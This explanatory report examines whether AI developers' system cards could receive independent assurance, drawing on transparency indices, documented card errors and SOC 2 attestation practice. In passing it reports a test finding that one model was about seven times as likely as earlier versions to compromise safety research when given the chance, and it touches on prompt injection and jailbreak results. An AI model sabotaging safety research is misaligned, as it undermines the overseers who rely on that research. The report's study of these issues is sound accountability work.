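# Independent assurance of AI developers' model documentation and system cards

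## What is a system card, and what would an auditor be vouching for?

A system card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the model, the safeguards around it, its known limits and the tests the developer ran. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publish one when they release a major model. Customers, regulators and researchers use these cards because much of the information in them is not public anywhere else. But the developer is describing its own product and holds most of the evidence behind the card.

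Financial reporting has a similar difficulty, because a company's managers write the accounts that people outside the company have to act on. Usually, an independent auditor examines the accounts and publishes a formal opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Accountants also give such opinions on non-financial documents, including management's description of its own computer systems. An opinion can be no more definite than the statements it covers, so whether an auditor could do the same for a system card depends partly on what the card contains.

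### From model cards to system cards and risk reports

System cards grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed publishing one with each trained machine-learning model, covering its intended uses, how its makers evaluated it, its performance across different conditions and groups of people, and any ethical concerns. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces what followed. Meta published prototype "AI System Cards" in 2022 because a product usually involves more than one model. Its early example explained how Instagram ranks a user's feed, which depends on several models and on product decisions that a description of any one model would miss. Meta also found that plain language made its explanations less precise, and that one badly chosen word could spoil an explanation. Gursoy and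 Kakadiaris used "system card" for a scorecard produced by a formal audit, but today's developers use the name for documents that don't come from an audit.

OpenAI brought the term to large language models with its GPT-4 System Card. More than fifty experts took part in the testing, and OpenAI warned readers that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations were incomplete.

Developers have never used the terms "model card" and "system card" consistently. Google DeepMind's model cards have much the same content as other developers' system cards. In the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry replaces "model card" with "system card" on page 13, and another still refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from the AI Research Center, distinguishes three kinds of document: a model card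 describes a model, a system card describes the assembled product, and an evaluation report records one particular test. Actual cards blur these distinctions. As the essay notes, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product that routed each request to one of several models, but its main evaluations covered only some of those models. An auditor would have to establish what a card describes before checking whether the description is true.

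A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a system card is released with each model and covers that model, while risk reports appear on a separate schedule and cover all of the company's models together. The August 2026 risk report, for example, describes Anthropic's models and actions as of 15 July. In the contents list of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the section on sabotage by a model begins with a claim about what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training, followed by a claim about what Anthropic found when it assessed the model's behaviour. Each new system card also states how the new model changes the risk report's conclusions, so an auditor could hardly examine the card's statements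 about risk without reading the report as well.

### Who writes these documents and who reads them

*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 studies of how documentation works in practice. It divides the people involved into producers and consumers. Inside a company, the same person may be both, as when engineers and data scientists write documentation and use it. Compliance staff use it to find risks, and executives use it to decide whether to launch. Consumers outside the company include firms that build products on the model, ordinary users, policymakers and researchers. Samadi adds journalists, who want an account of risk they can cite, and business customers, who want reassurance.

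Winecoff and Bogen conclude that no single document can serve all of these readers equally well. A long technical report suits researchers but is too hard for most other people to follow, and a file that satisfies a regulator may lack the practical detail a software firm needs. This matters for an audit because an auditor asks whether an error is large enough to change what a reasonable reader would decide. A wrong score on a medical benchmark could mislead a hospital choosing a model but make no difference to an agency worried about cyberattacks.

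### What a 2026 card contains

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The layout has changed little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through these cards section by section, found no meaningful change in the 5.2 card's account of training.

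The September card opens with three pages on training data, paid data workers, usage rules and external testing, with less than one page on training data and process. The next thirty or so pages cover the catastrophic risks that Anthropic tracks under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and AI that acts against its overseers. The following sections cover cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, and agents, meaning models that take actions with software tools. The longest section, at nearly fifty pages, is the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. Anthropic then discusses the model's possible welfare and devotes forty pages to capabilities such as coding, mathematics and office work.

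Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a web page on 3 September, and by 29 September its change log had six entries. OpenAI had reworded parts of the alignment section, removed a chart, corrected some scores and added appendices on other products. Any audit opinion on such a card would need to name the version it covers.

### Five kinds of statement

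A card contains different kinds of statements, which an auditor would have to treat quite differently. The five categories below are this report's own, and developers do not label their statements this way. All the examples come from Anthropic's September card.

| What the statement is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Which model this is | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and differ in their safeguards. |
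| How the developer ran a test | Participants in the human-run biology and chemistry tests generally used an earlier version of the model, without safeguards, along with web search and research tools. |
| What the test found | The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks; Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. |
| Which safeguards operate | Classifiers screen for dangerous chemistry and biology in real time, and access controls govern who is exempt from them. |
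| What the developer concludes about risk | The model does not cross the "CB-2" threshold, the point at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. |

Even the identity of the model can be unclear. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as the same model with more permissive safeguards and in another as having no safeguards, perhaps because it tested the model without them.

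Test results are hard to interpret without a description of how the test was run. Anthropic's biology tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. The company recently updated its software for running the test. On the new version, Claude Mythos 5 scores 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scores 0.55; on the old version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful for weapons risk, and it may well be right. But which model scores higher depends on the software version, so a reader who saw only one pair of scores could draw the wrong comparison.

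Some sentences are also easy to mistake for a different kind. Anthropic reports that it has not found evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). This is a finding, not a description of the safeguards, and its value depends on how hard Anthropic and its testers looked.

Conclusions about risk are the hardest for an auditor to verify. Anthropic supports its CB-2 conclusion by citing weaknesses that its testers saw in the model, including few novel ideas and poor strategic judgment, but it acknowledges some uncertainty. Two chemistry experts who tested the model judged its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. An auditor could confirm from Anthropic's records that the experts gave those ratings, but could not use those records to settle whether the model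 crosses the threshold.

Informed readers dispute such conclusions. In his review of the 5.2 card, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's CB-2 decision but rejects its decision on a separate threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic gave two reasons in the September card for placing Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. One was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns a different internal model, though one he considers reasonably close in ability. Even perfectly accurate test scores would not settle this dispute, because it is about how much evidence should be enough.

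### The company, the auditor and the reader

Assurance is an independent party's reasoned conclusion about whether something meets stated criteria, written for readers outside the company examined. It always involves three parties. The company is responsible for what is being examined and, in the case of a system card, writes the description. The auditor gathers evidence, compares the description with criteria that readers can also see, and reports a conclusion. The reader uses that conclusion to make a decision. Advice that a consultant gives only to the company that hired it is not assurance, because it has no outside reader. Neither is a company's check of its own work, because there is no auditor. Most of the testing in Anthropic's card is this kind of self-checking, done in-house. The card also includes a review of the alignment assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own family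 of models, so that review is not independent.

People use "audit" for several different jobs, and looking at a single claim helps to distinguish them. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model's success rate against indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In this type of attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

Testing the model means launching attacks and counting how many fail. The result is a score, and the person who produces it is an evaluator. Gray Swan, an outside company, worked with OpenAI on a separate set of such tests. (What Anthropic terms an "automated behavioral audit" is also a test in this sense.)

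Auditing the company means comparing its conduct with rules. An auditor might ask whether, before releasing the model, OpenAI completed the tests that its own safety policy requires.

A certification body certifies a management system by checking that a company has the processes a standard requires, such as assigned responsibility for risk and regular internal review. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management system standard for AI. Certification does not depend on what share of attacks the company's model resists, so a company could hold the certificate with a rate of 60% or 99%.

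To attest to a description, an auditor checks whether the evidence supports OpenAI's sentence. The auditor asks whether OpenAI ran those attacks on the model named in the card and got that figure, and whether it left out anything that would change how a reader understands the number. The auditor then signs an opinion on the text. Accountants have an established procedure for this kind of engagement, with its own rules on evidence and wording, and a system card would call for the same kind.

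A card on its own provides none of this. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a model card as a structured disclosure and warns that discussing safety does not by itself make a system card independent assurance.

### Why readers cannot check a card themselves

The main obstacle is that the evidence is confidential. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix. Some of its biology scores come from a version of the model without safeguards, which the public cannot use. OpenAI bases one comparison in the Astra card on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work, and draws some of its safety tests from real conversations with users. Anthropic's card links to a redacted copy of the August risk report.

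Developers often have good reasons to withhold material, including privacy, security and the danger of helping someone build a weapon. The AI Research Center's essay accepts these reasons but asks developers to state what category of information they have withheld, why, and who may see it. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the developer kept a finding private or never ran the test. Winecoff and Bogen write that a company may keep complete internal records that outsiders never see, and that its public documents may not reflect the most relevant parts of them. An auditor would have access to the internal records and a duty to report on the public text without revealing confidential information.

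The other obstacle is a lack of expertise. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must design DNA fragments that would pass gene-synthesis companies' screening systems and then assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten target viruses. Anthropic cautions that the automatic grader may reject workable approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. A reader would need to know both virology and how language models are tested to judge the significance of that one success.

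Anyone with access to a released model can run public benchmarks on it. But the public gets Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on, while Anthropic ran its main biology and cyber evaluations on Mythos 5.1 or on earlier versions without safeguards. An outsider might get a low score only because the classifiers blocked the questions.

### A true description and a safe model

An auditor who vouches for a card's accuracy would not be vouching for the model's safety. For example, OpenAI states in the Astra card that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If that is true and the rest of the card is also accurate, an auditor could give the card a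 clean opinion despite the dangerous capability it describes.

The same card also gave incorrect scores for Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. OpenAI had misconfigured the runs, and it corrected the scores on 22 September, after the card had carried them for nineteen days. The correction did not change how dangerous the model was, and a harmless model could also have a false card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 needed a similar correction, to a statement about which public puzzles the company had used in training.

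Whether a system card is accurate and whether the model is safe are related questions, because people judge safety partly from what developers tell them, and a false card could hide a serious risk. The questions are closest where a card states the developer's conclusions. For example, an auditor could give an opinion that Anthropic reached its CB-2 conclusion through the process and on the evidence it describes. An opinion that the conclusion is correct would be a judgment about the model itself. A reader who mistakes the first opinion for the second will trust the model more than the auditor's work justifies.

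## How accurate and complete are system cards today?

System cards can omit information or contain errors. Researchers have studied omissions fairly systematically, since anyone can compare a published card with a checklist. Errors are much harder to study without the developer's records. Most known errors are ones that a developer corrected or that outside testers happened to find.

### How much developers disclose

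The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, is one of the few measures that cover several years. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

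The researchers approached 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on their own disclosures, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic and xAI, from websites, model cards and other public documents. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Even specialists who spent weeks on the public documents missed information that the companies were willing to share.

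The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business press, was still reporting the fall as news in October 2026, though it cautioned readers that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. The researchers also made some of the old ones stricter, so a company no longer earns a point for a vague list of what its model can do.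 Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies first published in the reports they wrote for the index. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

These scores measure disclosure, not accuracy. A company earns the point for stating the size of its training data whether or not the figure is right, because the researchers had no access to internal records. The scores also depend heavily on what the researchers choose to count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI's documentation about 80% complete, giving 45% of the total weight to safety tests and critical risks and only 5% to hardware, software and energy use. The index gives 34 of its 100 points to the resources behind a model, and xAI earned at most three of those. The two studies also looked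 at different versions of xAI's model.

The 80% figure is weak evidence. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models label each item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. They describe their framework as having 23 subsections, but their table of it lists 36. Their survey of headings is more useful. In 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, they found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Their survey followed a much larger one by Liang and colleagues, who analysed 32,000 cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a similar problem with companies' system cards, whose sections, metrics and risk categories differ so much that customers can hardly compare vendors.

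### What readers learn about the tests

Test results take up most of a modern system card. The transparency index found that companies publish their scores but seldom publish what an outsider would need to check them.

| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
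| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks for commercial reasons. High capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company. Although many companies publish a document called a model card, Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

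Only four of the 13 companies had published risk test results by the time they released the model. The index does not show whether the other nine ran no such tests, published too little or published late. An auditor could easily establish the dates, but a card published months after the model can still be accurate, so an opinion on its contents would not cover the delay unless the criteria set a deadline.

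*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks more closely at three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares the chemical and biological weapons tests in each report with STREAM, a checklist of what an outside expert needs to know to interpret such a test. For most tests, two of the authors made separate assessments, and all three then resolved the disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results.

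For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. But each report met far fewer for any single test, with Anthropic meeting at most 11 of 23 and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the three developers fully described how its testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The comparison is a little harsh on the developers because STREAM did not exist when they wrote the reports, but each left out things that a competitor had included. For example, all three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave the margin of error for its score but no human score for comparison, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human score but no margin of error.

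A long system card can still be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, 36 of them on severe risks. That card met fewer than half of the STREAM criteria on its best-documented test.

Test settings are often missing outside developers' own documents too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19 organisations and found that 202 lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. OpenAI had reported only 27 of the 213 results, so most of the gaps were in other organisations' reports. But at least 16 of OpenAI's 27 must also have lacked a setting, because only 11 of all the results had both. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems,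 three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a reader who saw only one of those scores would not know how much they varied.

Outsiders could not reproduce some results even if they had the full settings. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that several of the strongest scores depend on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot use, and that OpenAI and Google have similar practices. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes the same complaint about Claude Mythos Preview,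 released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published their own tests, but key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and no third party could repeat the work behind the safety claims. The same paper notes that Anthropic built one of its tests on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could reproduce it, which shows that reproducible testing is possible when developers choose to do it.

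Developers can also stop disclosing information they used to publish. Simula reports that Anthropic dropped certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. The tables of contents of two Anthropic cards are consistent with this. The Mythos Preview card, from April, has a section of about four pages on contamination. The June card has no section with that heading, though some of the material may appear elsewhere in its roughly 300 pages. Simula still rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on contamination. An auditor with an earlier card would quickly spot a dropped section, but could object only if the criteria required the information.

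Many products have no system card. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only four have their own, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Leon Staufer, who led the work, argues that developers document the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on it, although the agent's tools, memory and planning also affect its safety.

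The last gap is in how developers get from test results to conclusions about risk. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He considers a document strong when an outsider can follow the reasoning from the capability tested, through the threshold and the safeguards, to the decision to release. Weaker documents present a polished conclusion without the rule that produced it. This is one author's qualitative reading, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests why such rules may be missing. It found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. Without a numerical threshold, an auditor would have nothing to compare a test score with.

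### Documented cases

The known cases range from a wrong label on a chart to a serious finding that few readers would notice.

OpenAI's choice of test format hid an improvement in its o3 model. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An older model, o1, had the same score. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

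This is a missing condition, though a mild one. OpenAI named the format but didn't explain how it might affect the comparison, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI did clearly explain a similar change to a different test in the same report. An auditor who checked the 59% against OpenAI's records would presumably have found it correct. To catch the problem, someone would have needed to know the test well enough to ask why two models of different ability had exactly the same score.

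Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological test scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from the tests' original papers and other published sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. An auditor could have found this omission without any internal records. But every number Google printed could be right, so the auditor would need a criterion that calls for a human comparison before treating its absence as an error.

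ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, meaning the software, tools and settings around a model during a test. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no developer and which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison. It scored 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

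Both scores are genuine. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true of the second score and clearly false of the first. If a card quoted 99.9% without naming the harness, the number would be accurate, but the missing condition would mislead most readers. An auditor would almost certainly catch this from the test logs. Here, anyone could have caught it, because the foundation published both figures. Outsiders would find it much harder to catch a developer that ran two harnesses in-house and printed only the better result.

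Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected two mistakes the next day. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's possible welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic did not say who had noticed either mistake.

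The misattributed quotation appeared in a section of anecdotes and probably misled nobody about anything important. The second correction matters more because readers give extra weight to an outside group's findings and may never look up the original. An auditor would probably have caught both errors by tracing the quotation to the saved conversation and asking Eleos for its final report.

"Wrong model" can also mean that a developer tested one version and released another. As Samadi notes, OpenAI disclosed in its o1 card that it had tested a near-final model and that the released one might perform somewhat differently. This lets readers allow for a possible difference when they interpret the results.

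On 11 June 2026, two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections of the system card that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". Only Fable 5 is open to the general public, so readers need the right label to know whether a score belongs to a product they can use. Anthropic also corrected a statement about Vending-Bench, one of its tests of practical work, because Fable 5 had done best at the "high" effort setting, not at "max". Auditors are good at finding errors like these, because each chart and each setting should match the record of a particular run.

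The same changelog also records a revision that followed a change to the product. The original card described a safeguard against people using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic then changed how the safeguard worked and rewrote the description. In the new version, the system passes the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models and, in Anthropic's own apps, tells the user which model answered. Simula criticises Anthropic for a background measure that lowered performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, which seems to be the original version of this safeguard. If so, Anthropic disclosed the measure in the card but not in the product itself. Nothing public suggests that either description was false when Anthropic published it, but an auditor's opinion on the 9 June text would have been out of date by 11 June.

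Anthropic's June card includes some tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Simula, the institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research when given the chance. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's, and does not mention the institute's result. Simula calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows, and finds comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

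Simula's criticism is less convincing on two other points. It lists weaker handling of conversations about self-harm among the regressions that Anthropic reported quietly, but Anthropic mentions that regression in the executive summary. Simula also reports weaker resistance to prompt injection, while Anthropic's summary cites the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for such attacks. Both could be true, since the card covers several tests of prompt injection. Simula does have a point about the safety research result, which the summary leaves out. An auditor could easily find the result in the card but would have to decide whether the summary is still fair without it, and internal records would help only a little with that.

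### The missing error rate

No published study appears to have checked a sample of statements from a system card against the developer's internal records. Nobody outside the companies can say whether one statement in fifty or one in a thousand is wrong, and the companies may not know either.

The documented cases cannot fill that gap, because they depend on what developers disclose and what outsiders can check. Anthropic features in several of them partly because it prints a detailed changelog at the front of its cards. A developer that fixed its mistakes silently, or never looked for any, would seem more reliable. Outsiders can also find faults much more easily in public benchmarks than in confidential tests of weapons knowledge or statements about internal safeguards, where readers most depend on the developer's word. Yet even OpenAI's wrong scores for Astra on HealthBench, a well-known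 test, went uncorrected for weeks.

There are also too few cases to tell whether the mistakes tend to favour the developer. The easier virology format made o3 look less capable than it was, which is bad for marketing but reassuring about biological risk. Anthropic's mistake about the Vending-Bench effort setting does not obviously benefit anyone. Its summary of Mythos 5 does favour the company, but through a choice of emphasis that a count of false statements would miss.

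## How does an auditor attest to a description that management wrote?

Like the reader of a system card, a business that keeps its data on another company's computers depends on the provider's account of its own system and can rarely inspect that system itself. In the United States, providers often address this problem with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The provider describes its system, and an independent accounting firm examines the description and signs an opinion on it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, publishes the standards and criteria for this work.

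Without an auditor's signed opinion, the document contains only the provider's own claims. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Company, describes a software supplier whose "SOC 2" had a system description, a list of controls and a statement by management that the company met them. The supplier had put the whole document together itself, so no accounting firm had signed an opinion.

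### The parts of the report and the rules behind it

A control is a procedure or mechanism that reduces a risk, such as a rule that a manager must approve each new user account. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* lists three components of a Type 2 SOC 2 report: management's description of the system and its controls, management's written assertion about them, and the auditor's report. The auditor's report lists the tests and their results, so readers can see individual failures even when the overall opinion is favourable.

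The auditor gives a separate opinion on each of these questions:

| Question | Type 1 (one date) | Type 2 (a period) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description present the system in accordance with the description criteria? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the controls, as designed, allow the company to keep its commitments? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the controls work throughout the period? | No | Yes |

Before SOC 2, auditors at the Department of Defense gave opinions on the same three matters under SAS 70, an American standard for this kind of report.

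In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, AICPA staff describe the current rules as building blocks. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. A standard from the 200 series, usually AT-C 205 for an examination like SOC 2, sets the level of service. Some subjects also have their own standard in the 300 series, including SOC 1, a related report on controls that affect customers' financial accounts. SOC 2 has none, so its auditors work from AT-C 105, AT-C 205 and the published criteria. In principle, accountants can therefore examine a new kind of description without waiting for a new standard, if suitable criteria exist.

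ISAE 3402, the international counterpart of the SOC 1 standard, sets out the auditor's steps in detail. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) contains the full text of ISAE 3402. A SOC 2 auditor follows a similar sequence under AT-C 205.

### What management writes

According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), management decides before the auditor starts which services, system and period to cover, whether to ask for a Type 1 or a Type 2 report, and which categories of control to include. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the other four categories (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) are optional.

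Management then writes the description using DC 200, the AICPA's list of description criteria. The auditor uses the same list to evaluate it. Linford & Company explain the nine criteria in a guide for providers:

| Criterion | What the description must cover |
|---|---|
| DC 1 | The services that the company provides |
| DC 2 | Its principal commitments to customers, and what the system must do to meet them |
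| DC 3 | The infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that make up the system |
| DC 4 | Significant incidents |
| DC 5 | The Trust Services Criteria that apply, and the controls for meeting them |
| DC 6 | Controls that customers must operate themselves |
| DC 7 | Other companies that run part of the service, and the controls expected of them |
| DC 8 | Any Trust Services Criterion that is not relevant, and why |
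| DC 9 | Significant changes to the system during the period (Type 2 only) |

The Trust Services Criteria in DC 5 are a separate list that sets goals for the company's controls, while DC 200 governs what the company must write about its system. An auditor needs both lists because a company's controls could be excellent even if its description of them is poor, and vice versa.

The accounting firm Plante Moran, in *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), called DC 2 and DC 4 significant additions. They took effect for periods ending after 15 December 2018. A commitment under DC 2 might be to keep the service available around the clock or to store confidential data where only authorised people can reach it. The auditor judges whether the company's controls are good enough to meet such commitments. A company that promises less therefore has a lower standard to meet, and a customer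 would be wise to compare the commitments in the description with those in its own contract.

On Plante Moran's reading, DC 4 requires management to disclose an incident only if it arose from ineffective controls and had a material effect. These are likely to be incidents that required public disclosure or a filing with a regulator, led to sanctions, or seriously affected the company's operations or reputation. Management then gives the nature, timing, extent and outcome of each one. Linford & Company also treats deciding which incidents to disclose as a matter of judgment. So a description that mentions no incidents may meet the criteria even though the company had several minor ones.

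The general rule behind the nine criteria is that the description must not omit or distort information that could be important to a reader's decision. But management writes for the common needs of many customers, and ISAE 3402 does not require it to include every detail that one customer might want. Winecoff and Bogen found that no single AI document suits every reader. The criteria offer a practical way to handle this by setting out in advance what every reader should get.

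Management can choose the format of its description, as the AICPA notes in its *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), which shows one possible layout. Moschella writes in *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2* that the main narrative about controls is usually about ten pages. The largest system cards are far longer.

Finally, management signs its assertion. For a Type 2 report, management states that the description meets the description criteria, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period. Under ISAE 3402, management must have a reasonable basis for this statement, so it can't sign first and leave the auditor to find out whether it is true.

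Linford & Company acknowledge that, in practice, the auditor often drafts the description and management then reviews it for completeness and accuracy. Management remains responsible for the text, but the auditor then evaluates its own writing. This arrangement is convenient for a small company with no experience of SOC 2, but it is uncomfortable for a reader who expected the auditor and management to work separately.

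Some examinations don't start with an assertion from management. In a direct examination, which the AICPA's *SSAE No. 21* (2020) introduced under AT-C 206, the auditor measures the subject against the criteria without management having done so first. A system card fits an assertion-based examination more naturally, since the developer has already published its own claims.

### Before the auditor accepts the work

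The auditor must be independent of the company and competent to do the work. ISAE 3402 also requires suitable criteria that are available to the report's readers, and a scope wide enough for the report to be useful. An auditor could not accept a description that covered only a harmless part of a system if customers needed to know about the rest.

Suitable criteria must be relevant, objective, complete and specific enough for people to apply consistently. "The company takes security seriously" is not a suitable criterion because two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it is true. A requirement to disclose the nature, timing and outcome of each significant incident is much more suitable, though auditors could still disagree about which incidents are "significant".

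The company must also agree to give the auditor all the relevant records it knows of, any further information the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to the staff who hold the evidence. A company that withheld its most sensitive records would fail this condition even if its description were accurate. If management asks to change the scope partway through, the auditor must be satisfied that the change is reasonably justified. Otherwise, a company could drop a system from the scope as soon as the tests began to go badly.

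### Testing whether the description is true

The auditor first learns how the system works and considers where the description is most likely to contain a material misstatement, meaning one that could change a reasonable reader's decision. (Materiality is harder to judge for claims about AI, and depends on the criteria.) The auditor then concentrates on the statements that carry the most risk.

Suppose that, according to the description, a manager approves every new user account before anyone can use it. The auditor has four basic ways to check this.

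- **Inquiry:** ask the managers and technical staff how approval works.
- **Inspection:** read the approval records and the system's settings.
- **Observation:** watch the staff deal with a request.
- **Re-performance:** carry out the check again independently, for example by matching a list of new accounts to the approvals, and compare the result with the company's.

Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must combine inquiry with other procedures, including observation and inspection of records, to determine whether the company has put the system in place. Inquiry alone is not enough because staff may sincerely describe a procedure that nobody has followed for months.

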